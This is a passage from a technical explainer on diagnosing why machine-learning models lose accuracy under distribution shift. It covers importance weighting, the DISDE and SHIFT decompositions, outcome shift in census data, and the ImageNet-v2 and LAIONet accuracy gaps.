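The researchers designed that shift to fit the assumption, so their tests on real changes are more informative. They trained models on data from one US state or year and forecast the accuracy gap for another. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points:

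| Dataset | SEES, continuous version | SEES, category version | Black-box shift estimation | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES usually did better than the simpler black-box shift estimation, though its category version did not on the insurance data. When only the class frequencies changed, both versions of SEES did slightly worse than black-box shift estimation. Both versions' errors also tended to grow as more features changed along with the labels.

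The extra freedom doesn't help when the features that SEES treats as stable change. If a new variant made 80% of infected people cough while the infection rate among older people stayed at 40%, 44% of older people would have a cough. The same calculation would put their infection rate at 60%, and the cough data wouldn't reveal the mistake.

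## Splitting a measured accuracy gap into its causes

When target labels arrive, an analyst can compare the forecast with the model's actual accuracy. This splits the accuracy gap into a part due to the changed mix of inputs and a part that the mix does not explain.

### The input part and the remainder

Take the earlier case of outcome shift in the three-region example, where the model's accuracy in region C falls from 70% on the source to 50% on the target and stays the same in A and B. Target accuracy is 80%, which is 12.5 points below source accuracy. Reweighted accuracy lies between the two figures and splits the gap:

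- Input part: source accuracy − reweighted accuracy = 92.5 − 86 = 6.5 points
- Remainder: reweighted accuracy − target accuracy = 86 − 80 = 6 points

The input part is the accuracy lost because the regions' shares differ between the source and target data, with accuracy in each region held at its source level. The remainder is the loss from changes within regions. Each region adds its target share times its drop in accuracy to the remainder. This is zero for A and B and 0.30 × (70 − 50) = 6 points for C, so the whole remainder comes from region C.

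For a general formula, let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x when labels follow the source's rule, and R_Q(x) its average loss when they follow the target's. Then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_Q[R_Q − R_P]

The first bracket is the input part, and the last term is the remainder. Importance weights give E_Q[R_P], the only quantity here that can't be measured directly from a sample.

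The remainder is the difference between two estimates, so it is hard to measure precisely. With 200 labelled target examples, target accuracy has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the remainder runs from almost 0 to almost 12 points. With 1,000 labelled examples, the interval runs from about 3 to 9 points.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) applies similar logic to credit scores that have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. It tests for a change in the composition of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes any unexplained loss to degradation of the model. That attribution needs more evidence, because the remainder also includes errors in the weights. In the three-region example, clipping the weights at 2 leaves the model and both populations unchanged but raises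 reweighted accuracy from 86% to 90%. The input part then falls to 2.5 points and the remainder grows to 10.

A missing region has a similar effect. If the source had no points in C, its accuracy would be 93.75%, and rescaling the weights to average 1 would give a reweighted accuracy of 92.9%. The split would assign 0.9 points to the inputs and 12.9 to the remainder. An analyst might conclude that the labels follow a new rule, even though the source has no cases from C to compare with the target's.

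### DISDE and the shared population

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, designed a split for populations that only partly overlap. Their method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), compares the two label rules only on inputs that are reasonably common in both populations. It does this with an imaginary shared population, whose density is

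s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This density is high only where both p(x) and q(x) are high. In the example, the shared population is 58.7% A, 31.4% B and 9.9% C. Region C has a small share because it is rare in the source, even though it makes up 30% of the target.

Nobody can collect data from the shared population, so DISDE reweights both samples to resemble it:

1. Measure the model's average loss on held-out source data and on labelled target data.
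2. Train a domain classifier on the inputs, and use its odds to find each point's importance weight w.
3. Give each source point a weight proportional to w/(1 + w), and each target point a weight proportional to 1/(1 + w).
4. Average the source losses with these weights to get the loss on the shared population under the source's label rule. Do the same with the target losses for the target's label rule.
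5. Arrange the four averages in order, from source to shared population to target, and subtract each from the next.

Both weights in step 3 lie between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so a few points with very large importance weights can't dominate the result. The source weight is half the relative ratio introduced earlier, with α = 0.5. In the example, a source point in C counts about 2.4 times as much as one in A, compared with 10.5 times under ordinary importance weights. The effective sample size of the source is about 8,300 instead of 3,770.

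The differences give three terms:

| Term | What changes | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Source mix to shared mix, with source labels | 92.5% to 91.0% | 1.5 points |
| Outcome | Source labels to target labels, with the shared mix | 91.0% to 89.0% | 2.0 points |
| Rare inputs | Shared mix to target mix, with target labels | 89.0% to 80.0% | 9.0 points |

The familiar-inputs term is large when hard cases that are reasonably common in the source are more common in the target. The outcome term is large when the model does worse on the same inputs under the target's label rule. The rare-inputs term is large when the model does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the source. Cai and colleagues caution that the boundary between the two input terms is partly arbitrary and suggest treating the terms as similar in practice.

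If C were missing from the source, the terms would be 0.5, 0 and 13.3 points. DISDE would thus attribute the loss from the missing region to rare inputs, whereas the two-part split includes it in the remainder. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses the same problem by redefining outcome shift so that it remains meaningful without full overlap. Its algorithm, DataShifts, estimates the sizes of the input and outcome shifts. The paper uses these estimates in an upper bound on the error, but the bound does not divide a measured gap into parts.

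The shared population can also be defined by other formulas. One takes the smaller of p(x) and q(x) at each input. In the example, it gives terms of 1.1, 1.4 and 10.0 points, which lead to much the same interpretation. Another keeps only inputs whose two densities are within a chosen ratio of each other, and weights those by p(x) + q(x). The outcome term is then 3.5 points if the range includes region C, and zero if it does not. Cai and colleagues avoid this version because the threshold is arbitrary, and report that their conclusions are otherwise not very sensitive to the formula.

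### Why the two splits disagree

The two-part split attributes 6 points to changes within regions, while DISDE's outcome term is only 2. Neither calculation is wrong. Accuracy in region C falls by 20 points under the target's label rule, and the effect on overall accuracy depends on how much of the population is in C. This table shows the model's accuracy for every combination of mix and label rule:

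| Mix of regions | Share in C | Source labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 5% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| Shared | 9.9% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Target | 30% | 86.0% | 80.0% |

The two-part split changes the inputs first, down the column of source labels, and then the labels, across the bottom row. It therefore measures the outcome shift on the target's mix, as 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. DISDE changes the labels in the middle row, where the same shift lowers accuracy by 0.099 × 20 ≈ 2 points. The other 4 points go into the rare-inputs term, which is 9 points but would be 5 if the labels had not changed. A small outcome term therefore doesn't rule out a serious outcome shift in an underrepresented region.

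An analyst could also cross in the top row. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) does this in its basic formula for consumer surveys in which a language model plays the customers. The formula distinguishes simulating the wrong customers from giving the right customers the wrong answers, and it measures the error in the answers on the simulated panel's own mix of customers. In the three-region example, the same order would attribute 1 point to the outcome shift and 11.5 to the inputs.

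*Why Did the Model Fail?* avoids choosing an order by treating the causes as players in a cooperative game. It assigns each cause its Shapley value, which is the cause's contribution averaged over every order. Here that gives (6.5 + 11.5)/2 = 9 points for the inputs and (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 for the outcome shift. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses weights from domain classifiers to separate more specific causes, such as a change in scanner settings and a change in how experts annotate images. However, an averaged contribution no longer describes the loss on any one population. Cai and colleagues also object that the game in *Why Did the Model Fail?* makes no allowance for inputs common in only one population.

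The two-part split is the natural way to measure how much accuracy the target loses through changed labels, if the weights are reliable and the source covers the target. DISDE is safer when some weights are extreme. Its outcome term tests whether the label rules differ where there is enough data to compare them. If the two methods disagree widely, comparing accuracy by region usually shows why.

### DISDE on census data

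Cai and colleagues first tested DISDE on shifts whose causes they knew. Their models used US census data from 2018 to predict whether a person had a job.

In one test, they trained a model in West Virginia without data on education and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE correctly attributed most of the loss to outcome shift:

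| Training data | Familiar inputs | Outcome | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

All terms are in percentage points, with standard errors of 1 point or less. Education affects employment, so people who match on every recorded variable were more likely to differ in employment between the two states. Adding education and retraining on data from West Virginia alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

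In the other two tests, the training sample had the wrong mix of ages and the target was the general population. When the sample contained nobody over 25, nearly all the loss in accuracy came from rare inputs, and accuracy on the target was 66%. Retraining with people of all ages raised it to 73%.

When the sample merely contained too many young people, the familiar-inputs term was larger and target accuracy was 69%. Weighting the existing training data to match the population raised accuracy to 80%. This supports the warning about the two input terms, because the rare-inputs term was still more than twice as large as the familiar-inputs term, yet the source had enough older people for reweighting to work. The 11-point improvement was larger than the original gap of about 7.5 points. This is possible because DISDE explains the errors of one fixed model, so its terms don't limit how much a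 different model could improve.

Cai and colleagues recommend using a bootstrap to put confidence intervals around the terms. They prove that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, but the proof requires every input to have at least a minimum chance of coming from each population, so it does not cover cases like the sample with nobody over 25. They also advise fitting the domain classifier slightly more closely than is best for prediction, because too smooth a classifier biases the terms. DISDE handles only measures that average over individual cases, which excludes the F1 score.

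### When matching the features moves the loss

DISDE can use any set of variables in place of the raw inputs, including a neural network's features. Cai and colleagues used this option to investigate why a popular method for adapting models to new populations failed on satellite images.

The task was to classify how people use land or buildings. The source images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of geographical regions. One model used empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary practice of minimising average loss on the training data. The other was a domain adversarial neural network (DANN), which also learns features that make source and target images hard to tell apart. DANN was no more accurate on the target. The terms, in percentage points, suggest why:

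| Model | Familiar inputs | Outcome | Rare inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

DANN removed most of the input terms, as intended, but a similar loss appeared in the outcome term. If a model gives the same features to an old image of a farm and a recent image of a factory, those features no longer go with the same label in both populations. The 5.3 points reflect this unstable relation between DANN's features and the label. They aren't evidence that people began to classify land differently, because the images and labels are the same for both models.

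Likewise, if an analyst computes importance weights from an embedding that does not capture the difference between two populations, the part of the gap attributed to inputs will be small and the remainder large.

### Searching for groups with large losses

Splitting the overall gap can also hide changes that cancel each other. If accuracy rose from 90% to 100% in region B and fell from 70% to 60% in region C, the remainder would be zero, because each region makes up 30% of the target. *ShapShift* (2026) describes splits into only input and outcome shifts as coarse-grained, and instead uses subgroups to explain changes in a model's predictions.

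Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for subgroups whose accuracy has fallen. Their method, SHIFT, applies the two-part split within each group. The analyst first sets a minimum group size ε and a tolerance τ, the largest acceptable rise in average loss. SHIFT then tests two null hypotheses:

- Input test: no group G of sufficient size has E_Q[R_P | G] − E_P[R_P | G] above τ.
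- Outcome test: no group G of sufficient size has E_Q[R_Q − R_P | G] above τ.

Rejecting a hypothesis means that at least one group has an unacceptable loss of that kind. Suppose that G contains regions B and C together. The model's accuracy on this group is 86.7% in the source and 70% in the target. With the target's equal mix of B and C but no change in labels, it would be 80%. The input loss is therefore 6.7 points (86.7 − 80), and the outcome loss is 10 points (80 − 70).

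If G is region C alone, the outcome loss is 20 points and the input loss is zero, even though C has a weight of 6. All points in C are alike, and the input test detects only a change of mix within a group, not a change in how common the group is. The minimum size also applies to both populations, so a minimum of 10% would exclude C, which makes up only 5% of the source. SHIFT can therefore miss the most underrepresented regions unless they belong to a larger group with a large average loss.

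There are too many possible groups to test separately, so SHIFT splits the data. It uses one part to fit models of R_P, R_Q and the density ratio, and to propose a group. For the outcome test, the proposed group is everyone for whom the estimated loss has risen by more than τ. The input test requires a search over many candidates, because the average in a group depends on the group's size in both populations. SHIFT then tests the proposed group on the other part of the data, with a correction for errors in the fitted models. The test may miss a real decline in performance if the proposed group poorly matches the affected people, but the search does not create false alarms.

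In simulations with ten variables, the change affected only people with extreme values of one variable. SHIFT detected the outcome shift in 56% of datasets and the input shift in 94%. The better of two standard tests for distribution shift detected them in 26% and 46%. Each comparison used only 25 datasets, so these rates are approximate.

If SHIFT finds a loss, it searches for a few variables that could explain it. The null hypothesis here is that a change involving only those variables accounts for the loss in every group, to within τ, and SHIFT flags the variables if the test does not reject it. A flag is therefore weaker evidence than a rejection, because with little data the test may fail to reject many wrong explanations. Singh and colleagues leave the final judgement to an expert.

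### SHIFT on insurance and hospital records

One of the two SHIFT case studies took a model from Nebraska that predicted who had public health insurance and applied it to people in Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7 points. SHIFT found both kinds of loss, and demographic variables were a possible explanation for each. The outcome test identified a group containing half of the target population, where accuracy fell by 19.4 points.

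Singh and colleagues then updated the model only for the affected group and only with respect to those variables. This raised the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one, from 69.2% to 74.8%. Retraining the whole model raised it to 73.0%, but the intervals for the two updates overlap, so this is weak evidence that the targeted update was better overall. In a group that full retraining had harmed, the AUC was 66.4% with the targeted update and 41.8% with full retraining, although the interval around each figure was more than 30 percentage points wide.

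In the other study, a model for predicting unplanned readmissions moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of the target patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both input and outcome losses. A variable that explains both may have changed meaning, so the team checked how each hospital had extracted it and found that the procedures differed. After the team corrected this, the input test no longer showed a significant loss.

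An input shift in the records does not always mean that the training data lack a type of patient. In this case, the visit count was inconsistent, so collecting data from more patients with unusual counts would have been a mistake.

### Outcome shift in tabular data

To find out which kind of shift is more common, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to data on income, house moves, health insurance, traffic accidents and taxi trips. The table shows seven of their comparisons, with the loss in percentage points:

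| Prediction | Source and target | Loss of accuracy | Due to outcome shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trip of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
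| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift by changing the mix of ages, and DISDE correctly found no outcome shift. The other six shifts occurred naturally. Moving a model between places mainly caused outcome shift, while moving it forward in time within New York mainly changed the inputs.

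Liu and colleagues report that outcome shift caused more than half of the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by over 8 points, though they give 80% in their introduction. Both figures are high, but the pairs share a handful of sources, such as California for income, so they are not 169 independent pieces of evidence. The measured outcome shift also depends on which variables were recorded, and the income data had only nine.

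Liu and colleagues think missing variables are the main reason. In image and language tasks, the input usually contains most of what a person needs to choose the label, but a row of census data omits much of what determines someone's income. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation and warns that source data may then provide little information about the target. When tabular data come from different places, an analyst should therefore expect that correcting the mix of inputs will often leave much of the accuracy gap.

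### Finding the region where the labels differ

Liu and colleagues also describe a way to locate an outcome shift:

1. Use a domain classifier to weight the source and target samples to the shared population, as in DISDE.
2. Train one model to predict labels from the weighted source data and another from the weighted target data.
3. Calculate how far apart the two models' predictions are for each point.
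4. Fit a shallow decision tree to these differences. Leaves with large differences describe regions where the label rules may disagree.

Without the weights, the two models might differ only because each was fitted mainly to a different type of input. The method needs enough labelled target data to train a model, whereas the two-part split needs only enough to measure accuracy. As with other methods of searching for regions, an analyst should confirm the result on held-out data.

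For the income model trained on California data and applied to Puerto Rico, the search used 20,000 source points and 4,000 target points. It found a region consisting mainly of college-educated people in fields such as business, law and education. Liu and colleagues reasoned that these jobs depend on communication, and that English matters differently for income where most people speak Spanish. They added English proficiency from the census survey to the model's inputs, and the loss of accuracy shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1.

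The new variable did not significantly help a model moving from California to South Dakota, so it was a remedy for only one pair of populations. In a separate test, adding 250 labelled points from the region in Puerto Rico improved five types of model more than adding 250 random points from Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues present the case study as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, and it covers one task, but it does show that an outcome shift, like an input shift, can occur in a region that can be described.

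### Missing variables and coarse regions

As the English-proficiency case suggests, an outcome shift may depend on which variables were recorded as well as on the two populations. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) analyse a hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the labels. If its distribution changes, the mix of inputs, the frequency of each label and the relation between inputs and labels can all change at once, even if that relation stays the same for any given value of the hidden variable.

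In one simulation, the label increases with the input within every population, but populations with higher inputs have lower labels overall, so a model trained on all of them together learns that the label falls as the input rises. Adding a variable that carries information about the hidden variable improved predictions for new populations. English proficiency and education may have been such variables in the census studies.

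Regions that are too coarse have the same effect. In the earlier example with two scanner types, accuracy on each type was the same in both populations, and overall target accuracy was 76.25%. The two-part split depends on whether the weights take the scanner into account:

| Variables compared | Reweighted accuracy | Input part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region only | 86% | 6.5 points | 9.75 points |
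| Region and scanner | 76.25% | 16.25 points | 0 |

Most of the gap looks like an outcome shift when the comparison uses region alone, but when it also includes the scanner, all of the gap comes from underrepresentation of the new scanner. The finer comparison gives a less biased estimate, but also a less precise one, because it relies on only 50 source scans from the new scanner.

Data on the recorded variables aren't always enough to show which explanation is right. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) points out that infinitely many changes could turn the source into the target unless the analyst assumes that something stayed the same or knows the causal structure. For text, *Omitted variable bias in language models under distribution shift* (2026) calculates how badly a model could perform if omitted variables had a given strength. When target labels are available, analysts can use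 the same framework in reverse to learn about that strength.

An analyst can test a plausible missing variable by adding it, estimating the weights again and repeating the split. If the remainder shrinks while the balance and overlap checks still pass, the variable probably accounts for part of it. The model should stay fixed during this test, because retraining it with the new variable, as in the census studies, changes the gap as well as the split. If no available variable reduces the remainder, an expert can relabel a sample of source and target cases from the affected region under one set of instructions. If the gap then disappears, it came from different labelling practices. A gap that persists suggests a real difference between the populations or a variable that neither dataset records.

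## Why ImageNet models score lower on ImageNet-v2 and LAIONet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test for image classifiers in the 2010s. Its usual test set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". Two research teams later each built a new test set for the same classes, and models trained on ImageNet scored much lower on both. Researchers then tried to find out how much of each accuracy gap came from differences in the kinds of images collected. Their main results cover models from 2012 to about 2022.

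### Rebuilding the test set

Years of testing on the same images might have inflated ImageNet accuracies. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the steps that had produced the original test set. Like ImageNet's creators, they took candidate photos from Flickr, choosing ones with upload dates similar to the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at grids of 48 images and ticked those that contained a named object.

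At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. A low value usually means the image is confusing or its label is wrong. Since such images are harder for models, the team chose selection frequency as the variable to match. They included some original test images in the grids to measure how selection frequencies were distributed in each ImageNet class. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range. The resulting test set of 10,000 images is called ImageNet-v2.

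Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error could explain only about 1 point. Overfitting to the old test set was also an unlikely cause, because the ranking of the models hardly changed and the more accurate models tended to lose slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Two more test sets from the same candidates show how much the selection rule matters:

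| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match ImageNet's frequencies (ImageNet-v2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, lower than any of the three new sets. If the measurements were comparable, models should have scored higher on all the new sets than on the original, but they scored lower on two.

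### How noise biases the match

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason models score lower on ImageNet-v2. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would accept an image. The estimate is right on average for any given image, but choosing new images whose estimates match those of the original images still produces a set that is too hard.

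Suppose there are only two kinds of image. Any worker has a 90% chance of accepting a clear image and a 50% chance of accepting an unclear one. The original test set is 80% clear, and the pool of candidates is 20% clear. Ten workers judge each image, and the new test set must contain the same share of images with each score as the original. The bias arises as follows:

1. A clear image has a 19% chance of getting exactly 8 acceptances, and an unclear image has a 4% chance.
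2. In the original test set, clear images are four times as common as unclear ones, so 95% of the images with a score of 8 are clear.
3. In the pool, unclear images are four times as common, so only 52% of the images with a score of 8 are clear.
4. The new test set takes its 8s from the pool, so almost half of them are unclear images that happened to score well.

Adding up all the scores gives these results for a model that is right on 85% of clear images and 45% of unclear ones:

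| | Original test set | Pool | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 80% | 20% | 65% |
| Selection frequency, as first measured | 82% | 58% | 82% |
| Selection frequency, measured again | 82% | 58% | 76% |
| Model's accuracy | 77% | 53% | 71% |

The model appears to lose 6 points, although its accuracy on each kind of image has not changed.

Matching is a form of importance weighting, with the pool as the source and the original test set as the target. Weights based on whether each image is truly clear or unclear would be 4 for clear images and 0.25 for unclear ones. When the weights are based on scores instead, every image that scores 8 gets a weight of 2.2, whether it is clear or unclear. A balance check on the same scores would show a perfect match, so only new measurements can reveal the error. The same error can occur when an analyst weights patients by a single blood-pressure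 reading.

Using more workers per image reduces the bias. Engstrom and colleagues show this in a simple model where selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of distributions between 0 and 1. Suppose the unfiltered pool's distribution has shape parameters α and β. With n workers per image, the new test set behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended distribution and the rest resembles the pool. If α and β are both 2, the share that resembles the pool falls from 29% with 10 workers to 9% with 40.

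### Correcting the gap

Engstrom and colleagues then showed ImageNet-v2 images and some of the original images to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. ImageNet-v2 was now 4.5 points lower, although it had been slightly higher in the first measurement.

Both averages were higher than before, probably because the new study accepted only workers with good records. To make sure that this change had not created the deficit, Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the bias in the data from 2019:

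- When they matched images using 5 workers' judgements instead of 10, the accuracy gap grew from about 12 to 14 points.
- When they chose images using five workers' judgements, the average frequency was 0.71 according to those workers but 0.69 according to the others.
- When they first removed the least accepted candidates, using separate judgements, the matched set had nearly the same measured frequency but about 3 points higher accuracy.

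All three results are what the noise explanation predicts.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated the accuracy gap without the bias by reweighting ImageNet-v2 so that its selection frequencies matched the original's. This amounts to the two-part split from the previous section, with selection frequency as the only variable compared. When they used the new measurements directly, the average gap fell from 11.7 to 5.7 points. But measurements from 40 workers still contain some noise, so this estimate had a smaller bias of the same kind.

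They used two methods to remove the remaining bias. The jackknife recalculates the estimate with one worker left out at a time and uses the change to predict the result with unlimited workers. It reduced the gap to 4.6 points. The other method fits smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to the model's accuracy at each frequency, allowing for the noise in the workers' counts. It left 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 points unexplained. About 8 of the 12 points therefore came from a difference in selection frequency that the matching was supposed to remove.

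The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the images or from overfitting. They could also include more bias of the same kind, since the correction doesn't account for some workers ticking more images than others. Two groups of workers, years apart, may also have applied different standards, and ImageNet's images had to pass selection by both, while ImageNet-v2's had to pass only the second.

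The models' errors on ImageNet-v2 still matter, even though this explanation accounts for most of the gap. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, found that five trained people were equally accurate on both test sets, while every model did worse on ImageNet-v2. Selection frequency also doesn't describe what makes an image hard. Recht and colleagues suggested small objects, unusual poses and photo filters as possible causes, and collecting better training images would require knowing which of these matter.

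### Later evidence on the labels

Many photos show several objects but have only one official label, so a model that correctly names a different object is marked wrong. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested whether this explains the lower scores on ImageNet-v2. With the official labels, 315 models scored 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and it was less than 1 point for 78 of the models.

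Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 is largely due to scoring with single labels, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the two sets were relabelled by different projects. Their labels for ImageNet-v2, from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), give 48% of images more than one valid label, while the ReaL project's labels for ImageNet give only 16%. When Shankar and colleagues examined 1,000 images from each set, the figures were 34.4% for ImageNet-v2 and 30.0% for ImageNet. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the ImageNet test set from scratch and found several valid labels on 33.3% of images, twice as many as ReaL. If the ImageNet-v2 annotators accepted labels more readily, counting any valid label as correct would raise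 accuracy more on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet and make the gap look too small.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two strong models agreed, and found that the models' answer contradicted the label for 11.15% of these images in ImageNet-v2 and 4.74% in ImageNet. From this they estimate that at least 436 ImageNet-v2 images are mislabelled. But they compared the ImageNet answers with their new labels, which list every prominent object, and the ImageNet-v2 answers with a single label per image. An ImageNet-v2 photo of a keyboard on a desk could therefore count as mislabelled if its label is "keyboard" and both models answered "desk".

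Human relabelling shows no clear difference between the label error rates of ImageNet and ImageNet-v2. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.9% of ImageNet-v2's labels are wrong, compared with 11.1% or 15.7% of ImageNet's, depending on who relabelled it. Wrong labels may still contribute to the gap in scores, because they seem to lower models' scores more on ImageNet-v2. In ImageNet-v2, 4.8% of images are mislabelled and missed by all 66 of Guo's standard classifiers, compared with about 2.5% in ImageNet.

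Newer kinds of models still show the gap. Guo also tested 36 models that learned from image captions or from very large image collections. They averaged 79% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNet-v2.

### Choosing images by their captions

While Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet's selection process, Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, deliberately changed it. They started from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with accompanying text, and chose images for each ImageNet class by the text alone:

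1. They kept images whose caption contained a name for the class, which left 21 million.
2. They used the text half of CLIP, a model that produces comparable embeddings for text and images, to measure how similar each caption was to the class's name and definition. Only close matches stayed. This step removes shoes from the "cougar" class, for example, because "puma" is a name for the animal and also a brand.
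3. They removed images that matched several classes, images tagged as unsafe, and images with the class name written in them.

The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet, and most of the best models lost at least 10 points.

The drop does not depend on one choice of text model or on poorly matching captions. With a different text model for step 2, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points. With only the 50 best-matching captions in each class, it fell by 7 to 10 points for models that do well on ImageNet.

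### Class frequency explains only a further drop

LAIONet's very uneven class sizes can't explain the drop of 5 to 12 points, because Shirali and Hardt calculated accuracy for each class and then averaged the classes equally. ImageNet's test set in effect does the same, so each class counted equally in both scores.

Weighting each class by its share of LAIONet, rather than equally, lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. The same weights also lowered accuracy on ImageNet's own images, because they emphasize classes on which models were already less accurate. Common classes show a weak but consistent tendency to be harder, perhaps because they include more varied objects.

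A comparison that used only LAIONet's natural class frequencies would have mixed the two effects. An analyst might then have blamed the whole drop on unfamiliar images, or tried to fix all of it with class weights.

### Less variety within ImageNet's classes

Shirali and Hardt used CLIP's image embeddings to measure how similar the images within each class are to each other. In almost two thirds of the classes, the images were significantly less alike in LAIONet than in ImageNet. Models also tended to do worse on the classes where LAIONet's images were more varied than ImageNet's.

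Models had trouble with non-rectangular pillows, statues of Egyptian cats, and a type of mushroom shown in a frying pan instead of a forest. These are underrepresented regions within a class, so class weights can't reveal them.

Some failures come from an outcome shift instead. ImageNet's "brass" class means a brass memorial, while many LAIONet images in that class show other brass objects. But Shirali and Hardt report that few classes have such extreme drops in accuracy, and that these classes barely affect the overall result.

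LAIONet's images do not seem to be harder in general. CLIP, which learned from captions instead of ImageNet's labels, was only 2 points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. However, Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet because they used CLIP to choose the images.

### Did ImageNet's selectors look at the image?

Shirali and Hardt attribute ImageNet's lack of variety to the way people selected its images. A worker who sees an oddly shaped pillow may not tick it, while a search for "pillow" in captions finds it whatever its shape. In their causal account, selection for LAIONet depends only on the caption, so once the caption is known, an image's selection gives no further information about how it looks. Selection for ImageNet also depended on the image itself, and this favoured typical examples.

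They support this with three tests. The first uses the three test sets that Recht and colleagues drew from the same Flickr candidates. The set with the lowest selection frequency, ImageNet-v2, was about as varied as LAIONet. As selection frequency rose, the sets became less varied and more like ImageNet. The noise in selection frequency matters little here because the test uses only the order of the three sets.

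The second test uses the original Flickr captions, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's images. Some captions fit their image's class poorly. On average, at least 5% of the other classes matched these captions better. Searching the text alone would probably not have put those images in their classes.

In the third test, Shirali and Hardt looked for the LAION image whose caption was most similar to each recovered ImageNet caption. If only captions had mattered, the two sets of images should have been about equally varied, but the LAION images were significantly more varied in almost 70% of classes. This test is less convincing than the first, because the captions are only roughly alike and the images come from the whole web instead of Flickr. Web images may be more varied than Flickr photos with the same caption, regardless of who selects them.

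LAIONet's selection also depended partly on the images themselves, because LAION's creators had already used CLIP to discard images that did not fit their captions. LAIONet therefore probably lacks some unusual images too, which would make it less varied than a text-only selection and its contrast with ImageNet too small.

Unlike Engstrom and colleagues, Shirali and Hardt do not estimate how many points of the drop their explanation accounts for. An analyst could estimate this by reweighting clusters of images within each class, if ImageNet contains enough unusual images.

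## Choosing between reweighting, new data and a narrower scope

The right remedy for a region depends on the model's error there, the number of source points it contains, and whether the labels follow the same rule in the source and target populations. An ImageNet model that fails on non-rectangular pillows needs more varied pictures of pillows, because giving the existing ones more weight adds no variety. In other regions weighting is enough, and in some neither weighting nor more data of the same kind will help.

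### From diagnosis to remedy

This table lists the possible findings in the order an analyst should check them:

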